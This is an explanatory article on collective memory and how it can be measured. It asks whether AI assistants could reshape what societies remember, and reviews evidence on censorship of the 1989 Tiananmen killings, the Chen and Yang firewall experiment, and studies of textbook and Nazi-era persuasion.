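# Could AI assistants reshape a society's collective memory of recent events?

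## What is collective memory, and how can a change in it be measured?

Collective memory is the set of accounts of the past that members of a group, such as a family or a nation, share and treat as their own. Few French people alive today saw the liberation of Paris in 1944, yet most could say roughly what happened and would call it part of their own history. Scholars have studied collective memory systematically since the 1920s, but governments have tried to shape it for far longer, through schoolbooks, monuments, censorship and, later, broadcasting.

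People have recently begun to learn about the past from AI assistants, which are chat programs, such as ChatGPT, that run on a large language model and answer questions in ordinary language. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to answer in a certain manner, and many assistants also look up web pages before they reply. An assistant generates a new answer each time, so two people who ask about the same riot may read different accounts of it. To judge whether assistants could change what a whole society remembers about the last few decades, by design or by accident, we need to know what a society's memory consists of and how to tell that it has changed.

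### Memory in groups

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs set out the first theory of collective memory in a 1925 book. *The Invention of Cultural Memory* (Erll, 2011) explains his argument that people mostly experience events with others, who later help them recall what happened. More fundamentally, people get from others the language, dates and ideas of time and place that they need to identify an event at all. Halbwachs called these social frameworks. On this view, even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has a collective memory, because he still thinks in the ways of the English middle class.

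The historian Marc Bloch, Halbwachs's colleague at Strasbourg, objected that Halbwachs attributed to groups a psychological process that only individuals have. The objection is fair when people speak loosely of nations that "remember", but it mostly doesn't apply to Halbwachs's fuller position, as Erll presents it. In that account, collective memory can be observed only in individual acts of remembering, and each person remembers from the standpoint of several groups at once. Measuring it therefore requires studying people and the things they make and keep.

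Halbwachs also noticed that people never saw most of what they "remember" about public life. In the chapter *Historical Memory and Collective Memory*, he discusses national events of his own lifetime that he knew only from newspapers or from the testimony of those involved. He called this a borrowed memory because it comes entirely from other people's accounts. Most people remember most recent wars, coups and disasters this way, so they have no experience of their own to check a changed account against.

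Witnesses are better placed, but they too reconstruct events when they remember them. Halbwachs described a remembrance as largely "a reconstruction of the past achieved with data borrowed from the present", and psychologists since Frederic Bartlett in 1932 have taken a similar view of individual memory. A person recalling an event pieces it together from fragments, general knowledge and present influences, including the wording of the question and what others have said since. That version then shapes the next recall. Going over some details can also weaken memory for related details that nobody mentions, an effect psychologists call retrieval-induced forgetting. Experimenters have exploited this reconstruction to produce false memories, which are confident recollections of things that did not happen or happened differently.

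The Egyptologist Jan Assmann later divided collective memory into two kinds. *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (Assmann, 2008) defines communicative memory as the kind people share in everyday talk. No specialists or institutions maintain it, and it reaches back about eighty years, the span of three generations who can speak to one another. Cultural memory is held in lasting things such as texts, rituals, monuments and holidays. Priests once maintained it professionally, as teachers and archivists do now. In the oral societies that the anthropologist Jan Vansina studied in Africa, a "floating gap" separates the two kinds. People know a great deal about recent times and the origin of the tribe, but almost nothing about the period between. The gap moves forward with each generation. In literate societies, schoolbook dates and monuments take over where living memory stops.

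An event of 1989 or 2020 therefore lies mostly in communicative memory. People who were there are still alive and can contradict an official version in conversation with their families. The two kinds of memory overlap, because a government can put an event into textbooks within a few years, but anyone revising recent history has to deal with living witnesses, unlike someone revising the history of the eighteenth century.

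AI assistants do not fit neatly into this scheme. In *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*, Assmann and Czaplicka (1995) describe everyday communication as an exchange of roles, in which the person telling a story soon becomes the listener. A chat with an assistant is similarly informal, but one company sets the terms for millions of these chats at once, which puts it closer to the position of a textbook publisher.

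### Four layers that can change separately

Take an invented case. In 2009 a ferry sinks off a town called Almery and 212 people drown, because the owner had chained the emergency exits shut. Four things now exist that a reviser might want to alter:

- the surviving record, which includes the coroner's file and passengers' photographs;
- the account in circulation, meaning what newspapers, schoolbooks, websites and assistants tell people;
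- what people privately believe;
- what they are willing to say.

Suppose the government orders newspapers and schoolbooks to blame a storm for the sinking. This changes only the account in circulation. The coroner's file is still in the court archive, and everyone in Almery knows about the chains and says so. If parliament then makes it an offence to slander the merchant fleet, the townspeople start telling pollsters that it was the storm, but keep talking about the chains at home. The record can also change on its own. If a burst pipe destroys the coroner's file, nobody's account of the sinking changes for the time being.

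Assmann and Czaplicka similarly distinguish between the archive, where cultural memory exists as a possibility, and the use each period makes of its contents. A file that nobody opens has no influence on what Almery believes, but it makes later recovery possible, so it should be counted separately.

Over time the layers affect one another. Communicative memory depends on talk, so if parents don't talk about the chains, even at home, their children learn only the schoolbook's version. The old belief can then die out even if the government never persuaded anyone who held it.

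### Revision, correction and the forms revision takes

Historians use the word "revision" with approval. James McPherson, as president of the American Historical Association, called it "the lifeblood of historical scholarship", because new evidence and new questions keep changing the interpretation of the past. Below, "revision" means only a deliberate effort to change what a society remembers, and excludes historians' correction of an account based on new evidence.

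The two differ in how people treat evidence, not in how much the account changes. A historian might find the ferry's maintenance log and learn that the crew had removed the chains that morning and that the hull had failed. Every textbook would need rewriting. But the historian publishes the log, deals openly with the survivors who remember chains, and gives up the new account if the log turns out to be a forgery. The ministry chose the storm as its explanation before it looked at any evidence. In 1987 the French historian Henry Rousso coined the term *négationnisme* to distinguish politically motivated denial of the Holocaust from legitimate historical revision, and his distinction also depends on how people treat evidence. Real cases are often less clear than the ferry, since a state can pay for honest research and dishonest textbooks in the same year.

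Revisers have several methods, and each would show up differently if researchers went to Almery and asked.

| Form of revision | What the government does about the ferry | What researchers would find |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Removes the sinking from news, schoolbooks and search results | Ignorance, above all among the young |
| Replacement | Teaches that a storm sank the ship | Confident wrong answers |
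| Reinterpretation | Admits the chains, and praises the owner for keeping smugglers out | Correct facts with a changed verdict |
| Flooding | Spreads stories of a storm, a bomb, a drunken captain and a foreign submarine | Scattered answers, and more people who say nobody can know |

A quiz on the facts would detect replacement but not reinterpretation, so a researcher has to know which form of change to look for before choosing an instrument.

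### What surveys and tests pick up

The simplest method is to ask people what they remember without prompting them. This measures recall, which understates what people know. Americans can name only about half of their presidents unaided. But when Roediger and DeSoto (2016) tested 326 people online for *Recognizing the Presidents*, participants picked out 88 percent of the presidents from a list of full names that included decoys. Similarly, someone who never brings up the ferry may recognize it at once from a photograph. Tests of memory for suppressed events often rely on recognition, as when a journalist showed Beijing students the 1989 picture of a man standing in front of tanks.

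Recognition tests, unlike recall tests, overstate what people remember. DeSoto and Roediger (2019), in *Remembering the Presidents*, note that people recognise more presidents than they recall, but also "recognise" some people who never held the office. The standard example is Alexander Hamilton, a famous founder. Unless a recognition test includes decoys, such as the names of people who were never president, it partly measures a general feeling of familiarity. Even a correct answer doesn't show which story the person associates with the face or name.

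A cohort comparison examines what people born at different times remember. It suits the study of revision through schools, because a new curriculum should produce a sharp difference between people taught just before the change and those taught just after. A single survey cannot cleanly isolate this effect, since younger people also differ from older ones in not having lived through the event. Researchers can address this by also testing people of the same age at different dates. In *Forgetting the presidents*, Roediger and DeSoto (2014) did both, comparing 415 undergraduates tested in 1974, 1991 and 2009, and then testing 497 adults aged 18 to 69 in 2014. In the 2014 group, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Faded Memories*, millennials, Generation X and baby boomers recalled the presidents about equally well. When recall varies this little between generations, a sharp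 break at the year of a school reform would be hard to attribute to age.

All these methods assume that people answer honestly. The economist Timur Kuran, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, gave the name "preference falsification" to choosing a public preference that differs from one's private one. People do the same with beliefs about the past. For the survey behind the EVZ Foundation's *Russia's critical memory*, interviewers from the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, questioned 1,626 adults about history in their homes in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war against Ukraine. Some may have given the answer that seemed safe. A survey of this kind measures the fourth layer, what people will say, and the researcher has to infer the third.

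Political scientists have a partial remedy called the list experiment. They show a random half of their respondents three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference of 0.6 suggests that about 60 percent of respondents agree with the sensitive statement, without any of them having to say so directly. In two online surveys in China in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, about 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list experiment's estimate was between 65 and 70 percent.

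Fear may not explain that whole gap. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues found that their lists made Vladimir Putin look 10 to 20 points less popular than ordinary polls did. To check the method, they ran a list about Fidel Castro, on whom Russians have no reason to lie, as they describe for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Castro's support also came out lower than in direct answers, by nine points. Longer lists seem to lower the count for reasons unrelated to fear, and the Chinese gap may contain some of the same error.

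Some researchers have treated refusals to answer as a sign of fear, but Shamaileh tested this practice by simulation in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* and found it inadequate. In *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism*, Baik and Shen (2025) instead sort respondents into types by their whole pattern of answers, which relies less on the researcher's guess about which questions are sensitive. For now, direct questions in a repressive state probably overstate belief in the official account, and list experiments may understate it. The gap between the two estimates is wide enough to hide a real change of ten points.

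### How fast societies forget when nobody interferes

People forget public events even without censorship, so an attempt to revise their memory should be credited only with changes beyond that ordinary loss. The best-known baseline is Americans' recall of their presidents. Every American student tested in 1974 could name Richard Nixon, but seventeen years later only about 60 percent could, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Teddy Who?*. Roediger and DeSoto found that recall declined in a roughly straight line across the eight or nine presidents before the current one. Extrapolating from that decline, they predicted that by about 2040 Americans will have forgotten Harry Truman as thoroughly as William McKinley, who died in 1901. John F. Kennedy is fading more slowly. Most presidents drop out of general recall within 50 to 100 years of leaving office, which fits Assmann's eighty years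 fairly well. However, every American school teaches the presidents' names, and memory of a single massacre or strike may fade at a different rate.

Attention falls faster. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes an earlier model that fits yearly data on scientific citations, patents, songs, films and biographies with the sum of two exponential curves:

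S(t) = C₁e^(−αt) + C₂e^(−βt)

Here S is the attention an item receives t years after it appears, α is a fast rate of decay and β a slow one. The formula is derived from the assumption that communicative memory, kept up by talk, fades quickly, while a little of it passes each year into cultural memory, which is kept in records and fades slowly. Suppose talk fades at a continuous rate of 75 percent a year and turns into records at a further 5 percent, while records fade at 3 percent. Attention then falls to about 7 percent of its starting level after five years and takes roughly fourteen more years to halve again. In the real data, the phase attributed to talk lasted about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for the biographies of athletes.

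The drop is even steeper on the scale of days. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) tracks mentions of public figures after their deaths. It models these mentions as a short-term burst that decays as a power law, plus a constant level that represents lasting fame. In the news, the burst shrinks to about 40 percent of its size each time the number of days since the death doubles. The burst fell below the constant level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

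Estimates of how long "communicative memory" lasts include two weeks, twenty years and eighty years. These figures do not really conflict, because Assmann counted how long people who can tell the story stay alive, while the modellers counted how often anybody brings it up. The modellers also infer their two kinds of memory from the shape of a curve, and a good fit with two exponentials does not prove that two social processes produced the curve.

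These curves have a more serious limit for the study of revision. Page views don't measure whether readers come away believing the story about the chains or the one about the storm, and a decline in views looks much the same whether censorship or loss of interest caused it. To separate those causes, a researcher needs a comparison group that the reviser can't influence, such as emigrants from Almery or people in a neighbouring country who saw the same ferry sink on their own television news.

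## How well has silencing an event worked?

In the spring of 1989, people gathered in Tiananmen Square in Beijing to mourn Hu Yaobang, a former Communist Party leader with a liberal reputation. The mourning grew into weeks of protest for political reform, and workers joined students in cities across China. On June 4, the army opened fire on civilians in Beijing. Historians' estimates of the dead range from 200 to several thousand (Xiao, 2025, *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history*). The Chinese government has tried for most of the time since then to keep the killings out of public speech and records, so they are the obvious case for judging how well suppression works.

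Emigrants are a poor comparison group because they differ in many ways from people who stay. In 2015, two economists came closer to a proper comparison by giving a random selection of Beijing students uncensored internet access and comparing them with students who had none. Their experiment is better evidence than interviews of why the silence lasts, though interviews are a better guide to what people know about 1989.

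### From a false account to silence

The Chinese government first promoted its own account of the 1989 protests. State television frequently showed a soldier whom "rioters" had killed and burned, as a contributor to Columbia Journalism Review (2019) recalls, and officials called the protests "political turbulence" that had justified a crackdown. The government later withdrew most of this account. By the twenty-fifth anniversary, GBH (2014) reported, the propaganda that had filled bookshops after the killings had vanished, and the books on their shelves did not mention the movement. A censor has good reason to make this change. People who saw the tanks need an explanation, but the same explanation would tell a child born in 1995 that there had been unrest for the army to put down.

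Schoolbooks changed less evenly. A contributor to a ChinaFile oral history, who was four in 1989, read about the "Tiananmen disturbance" in a middle-school textbook in rural Shandong, presumably around the end of the 1990s. In 2019, the journalist Eric Fish wrote in Time that most textbooks left the protests out and some described a riot. Teachers had some discretion. In Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Keeping June 4th Memories Alive* (2016), one young person remembers a teacher saying, in very neutral language, that soldiers "quelled the movement that day". Another said a university teacher told the class that there were videos online but he couldn't show them.

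Censorship is more thorough online. Xiao obtained more than 230 pages of instructions that Chinese social media platforms had prepared for the companies that manage their video creators. Software scans every post, and a video that attracts attention or matches a sensitive pattern may then go through up to four levels of human checks. One internal memo reads "Delete first. Review later." A 2022 training manual for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, classes the photograph of a man blocking a column of tanks as a "subversive picture" and warns that "one banana and four apples in a line" could also set off the algorithm. Other guidelines prohibit candles and flowers that might be commemorative.

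This caution leads censors to delete remarks that contain nothing forbidden. When the American skater Alysa Liu won Olympic gold in February 2026, people on the platform RedNote asked why her father, who had taken part in the 1989 protests, was controversial. A student from Wuhan advised them to look up his background. Her comment didn't mention the protests, but the platform deleted it within hours, she told The Washington Post (*Despite censorship, young Chinese are learning the truth about Tiananmen Square*, 2026).

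For *A Randomized Experimental Study of Censorship in China*, researchers set up their own social media site in China and hired Chinese firms to install the censoring software that existing sites use. They found that sites routinely publish criticism of leaders and policies but are much more likely to censor posts that could bring people together to act. Any mention of June 4 reminds readers that people once acted together in enormous numbers. The government also punishes offline commemoration. The human rights organisation HRF (2026) says the Hong Kong lawyer Chow Hang-tung is among those still detained for it.

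The government has changed two of the four layers by removing the event from the account in circulation inside China and making people afraid to talk about it. It cannot reach a third layer, the photographs, footage and testimony held abroad. The last layer, private belief, is the hardest to observe.

### What younger people know

The best-known evidence comes from the journalist Louisa Lim, who showed the tank photograph to 100 students at four Beijing universities. GBH reported that 15 identified it as Beijing in 1989. Nineteen thought it showed a military parade, and others guessed South Korea or Kosovo. Because these were university students in the city where the event happened, many readers took the result as proof that the government had erased it from memory.

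The test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Writing in Columbia Journalism Review, members of a collective of Chinese journalists objected to television crews who had repeated the exercise with passers-by in 2019. They said the photograph, which stands for 1989 in the West, was never widely seen in China. Someone might know from an uncle that soldiers shot people in Beijing and still have no idea what the man with the shopping bags is doing. They also said that people who do recognise the picture have good reason to deny it. One CBS reporter interviewed a young woman while police looked over her shoulder and took photographs.

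The first point applies fully to Lim's test, and the second applies at least partly. One of her students called the subject sensitive, said he thought he couldn't talk about it, and left almost at a run. Her 15 percent is best read as a minimum for the share of those students who knew of the killings. Because she chose the students informally, we can't extend the figure to young Chinese people in general.

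Longer conversations gave a different result. Fish interviewed more than 130 young people from different regions and classes for a book, and found that complete ignorance by their twenties "was the exception rather than the norm". A migrant worker in Shenzhen raised the subject himself by miming machine-gun fire. He had few details, but he knew that most of the dead were workers. Fish cautions that these are anecdotes, and people who agree to talk at length to a foreign writer may know more than those who don't.

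Other reports suggest that fewer young people know about the crackdown. In Radio Free Asia's *China's Young People 'Know Little' of 1989 Tiananmen Massacre*, a high-school teacher in Hunan said that most of her students had never heard of June 4. *演算法抹不掉的歷史餘燼 中國90後的六四震撼* (2026), from Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, says that "very few" people born in the 1990s know of the crackdown, though it is unclear whether anyone counted them. Part of the disagreement is probably about age. A sixteen-year-old who has heard nothing may well hear something by twenty-five, at university, at work or abroad. The rest is about what counts as knowing. Fish would count someone who has heard that something bad happened in 1989 as informed, but that person might well fail a quiz about it.

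People who find out tend to do so by accident. In 2023 Radio Free Asia asked Chinese Twitter users born after 2000 how they had learned of the killings. It received nearly 1,400 replies and published some of them in *China's young netizens share how they learned about 1989 Tiananmen Massacre*. Since China blocks Twitter, everyone who replied already knew how to get round the censorship, so the replies cannot show how common such knowledge is, but they do describe how some people came by it. At one international school, the teachers had sealed the sensitive pages of a history textbook before handing it out. The pupils tore the seals open, saw a man standing in front of a tank, and had to write self-criticisms. Another respondent was watching a historical film with his parents when his mother remarked that a scene of servants washing away blood was "just like 64", meaning June 4. His father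 signalled to her to stop, and the son looked it up.

People may disbelieve even a true account of a suppressed event. A Chinese student at a school in upstate New York saw footage from Tiananmen in class and assumed it was American propaganda. She told Fish that she had grown up in China and loved reading history, so she would surely have known. Her reasoning was sensible, because in most countries, if nobody has ever mentioned a massacre in the capital, it probably didn't happen. Suppression first keeps the event from people like her, then makes it seem incredible when they learn of it. She changed her mind only after a painful spell of searching on Google, which is blocked in China.

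### What happened when students could read anything

The fullest test of censorship is a field experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They recruited about 1,800 undergraduates at two Beijing universities, one of them among the most elite in the country, without telling them the study was about censorship. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get past the "Great Firewall", which blocks foreign websites. About two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 received a free 18-month subscription to such a tool, starting in December 2015.

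A random two-thirds of the students with free access also got four months of encouragement to read foreign news. For the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked websites and how differently those sites reported events. For the next two, they could earn $2.50 for answering each of four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Some students without access received the same material, which let the researchers separate the effect of reading the news from the effect of being encouraged to read it.

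Access alone had little effect. Only 55 percent of the students who got the anti-censorship tool without encouragement activated it, although setup took less than a minute and the researchers sent several reminders. By comparison, 86 percent of the students who won a free account on a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Among the students who regularly used the anti-censorship tool, fewer than 5 percent visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. The regular users spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

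The newsletters also made little difference, so unfamiliarity with foreign newspapers was not what kept students from reading them. The quizzes did increase reading. Encouraged students who had switched on the tool went from almost nothing to an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. By comparison, the paper's American subscribers average 12.9 minutes on its website. During the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution in May 2016, which Chinese media barely covered, encouraged students spent about nine minutes on the site and students with access alone about two, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). When the free subscription to the tool ended, 23 percent of the encouraged group paid to renew it, and 52 percent either renewed or intended to buy another tool.

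The reading taught students about censored events. In Chen and Yang's 2018 manuscript, encouraged students correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven questions on recent censored news, and did no worse on news that Chinese outlets had covered. They were also 42.4 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Practically nobody claimed to know of the "Tomorrow Revolution", an uprising the researchers had invented as a decoy. The questions did not go back as far as 1989, but the encouraged students also began to spend more time on Wikipedia. Chen and Yang suspect that censored news had made them curious about censored history.

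Attitudes also changed. On a scale of zero to ten, the encouraged students rated the government's handling of the economy 1.25 points lower, and its handling of politics 1.31 points lower, than students who had not been reading foreign news. Their trust in the central government was 21.3 percent lower, and they were 64 percent more likely to plan graduate study abroad. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the published study, gives the same figures for trust and study abroad. The encouraged students were no more likely to say they had joined a protest.

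Fear does not seem to explain much of why so few of these students looked on their own. They knew that the service logged their foreign browsing, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used it at least once for pornography, much of which is blocked in China. A payment of $2.50 is also unlikely to overcome strong political fear. In a list experiment that Chen and Yang ran at the start, 69.7 percent of students indirectly declined to say that they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9 percent declined when asked directly. That gap is very small compared with those that list experiments found in China in 2020. The students were perhaps this candid because the researchers had promised to erase the data rather than hand it to officials.

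Chen and Yang's preferred explanation is that the students underestimated what they were missing. Almost all of them knew that China censored the internet, but those who had never got round the censorship expected foreign news to add little to what Chinese newspapers told them. They therefore didn't look, and didn't discover their mistake until they were paid to read foreign news for a few weeks. Chen and Yang admit that habit could produce a similar pattern, but habit alone wouldn't explain why the students also revised their opinion of how much domestic papers leave out.

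### Why so little passes from one student to the next

A censor can tolerate a few curious readers as long as they don't tell many others. Chen and Yang could measure how much knowledge spread between roommates because students in Beijing live four to a room, and by chance some rooms had treated students and others didn't. If a student read foreign news and knew of a sensitive event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

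A simplified example shows how little news spreads when students tell their roommates. Suppose that 5 percent of students read about an event on a blocked site and nobody else has heard of it. A student who doesn't read such sites has three roommates, so on average she has 0.15 informed ones. Each informed roommate raises her chance of knowing by 12.7 percentage points, so her chance rises by 0.15 × 12.7, or about two percentage points. Just under 7 percent of students now know about the event. The story doesn't spread much further, because each informed student informs only about 3 × 0.127 ≈ 0.4 roommates, and a story keeps spreading only if each person who hears it passes it on to more than one other on average. Even if each student talked to twice as many people, the figure would still be below one.

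Chen and Yang ran a fuller version of this calculation on one event, the 2016 leak of offshore financial records known as the Panama Papers. They used the experiment to estimate how much access and encouragement increased students' reading, how much students learned from it, and how often they told their roommates what they had learned. They then combined these estimates to simulate the whole student population.

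| What every student receives | Share who could answer a question on the Panama Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | about 65 percent |
| Free access | about 68 percent |
| Free access and encouragement | 98 percent |
| The same, after the free access ends | above 90 percent |

Giving everybody the tool would have little effect, but modestly encouraging people to use it would inform nearly everyone. About half of the overall gain would come from students' own reading and half from their roommates. Conversations between roommates matter much more once many students read, because the few who read before the experiment mostly roomed with one another. Three-quarters of them had a roommate who also used such a tool, compared with about a quarter of other students.

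The optimistic part of this result is more doubtful than the pessimistic part. News of the Panama Papers spread unusually easily. Among students with no foreign access of their own, 56 percent knew of the leak if no roommate was in the encouraged group and 78 percent if one was, a much larger difference than for most of the other events. News of a local massacre or strike would probably spread less. The last row of the table also assumes that 72 percent of newly exposed students would go on paying. That is more than the 52 percent of the encouraged group who renewed or said they would buy another tool, though the two shares may refer to differently defined groups. Finally, the simulation assumes that the government's behaviour would not change, but Chen and Yang point out that the government would be likely to crack down if the entire population gained access.

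Students may keep quiet about censored news because it is risky to discuss, or because they assume their friends already know. But politics may matter less than one would expect. An earlier study of Harvard undergraduates, which Chen and Yang cite, found that politically neutral information passed between friends at a rate of 10.3 percent, close to the Beijing figure. Most people don't relay most of what they read. People who haven't heard about an event can't make up for this by asking, since they don't know what to ask about. Families are a partial exception, because parents who witnessed violence often tell their children.

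### Censorship as inconvenience

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that the holes in the Great Firewall are part of how it works, though observers have often taken them as a sign that it was failing. In her account, much Chinese censorship takes the form of friction, in which the government makes information slower, more expensive or more awkward to reach instead of forbidding people to read it. When a page takes too long to load or a search result appears on the tenth screen, most people give up without noticing that anybody has stopped them. Chen and Yang quote her as saying that the system leaves an ordinary citizen with "very few explicit constraints".

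At the time of the experiment, tools for getting past the firewall were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. Yet only around 3 to 5 percent of internet users relied on them. The government sometimes cut off the cheaper services for a few weeks, for example during the annual session of parliament, but left the more expensive ones running, presumably because businesses needed them. Friction also has an advantage over conspicuous blocking, which can provoke curiosity. The sudden loss of Instagram in 2014, for example, led many users to look for ways around the firewall.

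Chen and Yang's experiment complicates this account. They removed almost all of the friction for students, for free, and the students still didn't read the news, so friction can't be what keeps an individual student away from it today. Friction works on people who already see little reason to look, and there are many of them in a country that has lived with it for a generation. Yang, who grew up in China, believes the censored internet itself produced this low demand by giving young people a separate web that suited their needs perfectly well. The experiment can't test that history, but Yang's explanation fits the finding that demand rose quickly once students had spent some time reading.

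### Newer events and a tighter wall

The firewall was easier to cross in 2015 than it is now. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026), a study of leaked internet traffic records, describes how the government has since made VPNs, the usual tools for crossing it, harder for ordinary people to obtain. In the western region of Xinjiang, only about 4 percent of traffic went to places outside China, according to Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026). The records suggest that VPN users were a few percent of the population, far below the 30 percent that people often cite. Xinjiang is the most heavily watched region in the country, so the national figure is probably higher. Still, the crackdown on VPNs suggests that the government does not fully trust low demand to keep people from crossing the firewall.

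It has some grounds for this. Around the 2026 anniversary, Chai Jing, a former presenter on Chinese state television, released a YouTube programme about June 4 that drew nearly half a million views in three days. HRIC reports that many young Chinese who discussed it already knew about the student protesters but were surprised that workers, nurses and a large part of Beijing's population had taken part. People who watch and discuss such a video are hardly typical. But their surprise suggests that many people who have heard of the event despite its suppression know only that there were students, a square and some shooting, and not the breadth of the movement that worried the government.

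The evidence on more recent events is much thinner. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some held up blank sheets of white paper, which gave the protests their name. Practically everyone lived through the lockdowns, so censors cannot easily make people forget them, but they can more easily suppress knowledge of the protests. Most people could have learned of the protests only from video clips, friends or foreign news, and if those who saw the clips behaved like the students in the Beijing dormitories, they told few others. Many Chinese people who remember the lockdowns vividly may therefore never have heard of the protests. Testing this prediction would require asking people who were teenagers at the time anonymous questions with decoys.

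Some recent suppression is more selective than the silence over 1989. In May 2026 an explosion at a coal mine in Shanxi killed 82 people, and the central government opened an investigation, so nobody was trying to hide the disaster itself. Censors deleted articles that named officials, documented falsified safety records or questioned the investigation, according to a monthly list of deleted material that HRIC summarises. The equivalent for the Almery ferry would be to report the sinking and all 212 deaths but remove every mention of the chains. A researcher who later asked people whether they remembered the explosion would find that most did, and could easily conclude that nothing had been suppressed.

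## How long does a replacement account last when schools and media teach it?

Deleting an event leaves a gap that people can later fill, as some Beijing students did once Chen and Yang paid them to read foreign news. A replacement account, like the story of the storm at Almery, fills the gap before anyone looks for what happened. Schools are the obvious place to teach such an account because nearly every child attends for years and has to learn what is in the textbooks.

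The effect of teaching a replacement account in schools is hard to isolate, because governments that rewrite textbooks usually change the newspapers and much else at the same time. Two studies come close. One uses the fact that China changed its politics textbooks province by province, and the other examines Germans half a century after the Nazis lost control of the schools.

### New textbooks, one province at a time

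Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced new politics textbooks in high schools, with the stated aim of shaping what students believed. The new books said that the government's authority rests on the rule of law and blamed unregulated markets for inequality. They also distinguished "orderly" political participation, under the Communist Party's leadership, from the disorderly kind. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

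In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used the books' staggered introduction to test whether they changed minds. The government introduced them in different provinces in different years. In each province, students who entered high school in the year of the switch used the new books for all three years, while students one year ahead kept the old books and took a university entrance exam based on them. Two people from the same town, a year apart in age, had therefore studied different material.

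In spring 2013 the researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. The students from thirteen provinces included some who had used the old books and some who had used the new ones. The researchers compared these two groups, then subtracted the difference between the same age groups in provinces where the books had stayed the same, because age groups also differ for other reasons.

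Suppose that in a province that switched in 2008, trust in local officials averages 3.0 out of 5 among students who started in 2007 and 3.3 among those who started in 2008. In a province that didn't switch, the averages are 3.1 and 3.2. The new books get credit for the difference between the two increases, which is 0.2. The full calculation does this for all provinces and years at once:

y = γ + δ + β × New + ε

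y is a student's answer, γ is whatever affects everyone in the same school year, and δ is whatever affects everyone from the same province. New equals 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the others, so β is the effect of the new books. ε covers individual differences.

The researchers' checks supported the study's design. About 94 percent of students correctly identified the cover of the textbook they should have used, given their province and year. Attitudes had not been moving toward the government's views before the switch. Trust in banks, charities and foreign investors did not change, so the new books had not simply made students more trusting in general.

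| What the government wanted | What changed among students |
|---|---|
| Trust in officials, and a belief that bribery is uncommon | Clear shift in the intended direction |
| A belief that China is democratic, with doubts about unrestrained democracy | Clear shift in the intended direction |
| Scepticism about free markets | Clear shift, measured by a single question |
| A stronger national identity that includes minorities | Small shift that could be chance |
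| Concern for the environment | Small shift in the wrong direction that could be chance |

Where the books had a clear effect, they changed attitudes modestly, by about 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. Some individual answers changed more. For example, the share of students who rated their trust in local government at 4 out of 5 rose by nearly 12 percentage points.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates. A persuasion rate is the share of people who hold a view after exposure, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all their questions was 8 percent. At that rate, if half of a class of 100 would have agreed with the government anyway, the textbooks would win over four of the other 50. Earlier estimates for the American television channel Fox News ranged from 3 to 8 percent. So the textbooks were about as persuasive as Fox News, or somewhat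 more so, but they did not persuade most of the students who would not already have agreed.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets. They were not clearly more likely to vote, join political organisations or work with students from ethnic minorities. Many had never had the chance to vote, so the researchers turned to a survey of older Chinese adults, in which people who trusted local officials protested less. They used this to project that the new books would make students 15 to 20 percent less likely to join a demonstration or refuse to pay taxes. That projection is weak evidence because it assumes that trust itself keeps people from protesting, and that it works the same way in both groups.

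Only 18.6 percent of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later took a paper version to the dormitories, and 347 of the 446 non-respondents they approached filled it in. In this group, the effects on trust in officials and views of markets were similar, but the effects on political behaviour and on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders were quite different. Peking University students are also unusual. They learned their schoolbooks exceptionally well, which might exaggerate the effect, but they have a reputation for criticising the government, which might reduce it.

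The study provides little evidence of how long a replacement account lasts, because in the provinces that allow a comparison, even the oldest students who had used the new books had left school less than three years before the survey.

### Germans half a century later

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, studied a much longer interval. They used the 1996 and 2006 rounds of a national social survey, which included seven questions about Jews. Their main sample contained 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents. They classed as "committed anti-Semites" anyone who chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale for each of three questions, including whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

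About 10 percent of people born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with around 3 percent of those born after 1950, according to Voigtländer and Voth's summary *Taught to hate* (2015). The share among people born in the 1920s and the 1940s was less than half that of the 1930s group. The 1930s group were 6 to 15 years old when the war ended and 56 to 76 when they answered. Old age doesn't explain their answers, because people born earlier were less extreme.

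People born in the 1920s only partly fit this account, although they too had spent years in Nazi schools. They were more hostile to Jews on average than other Germans, but the men among them were no more likely to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived to take part in the survey in places with more antisemitic activity. The explanation is plausible, but they needed it only because the main result did not hold for these men.

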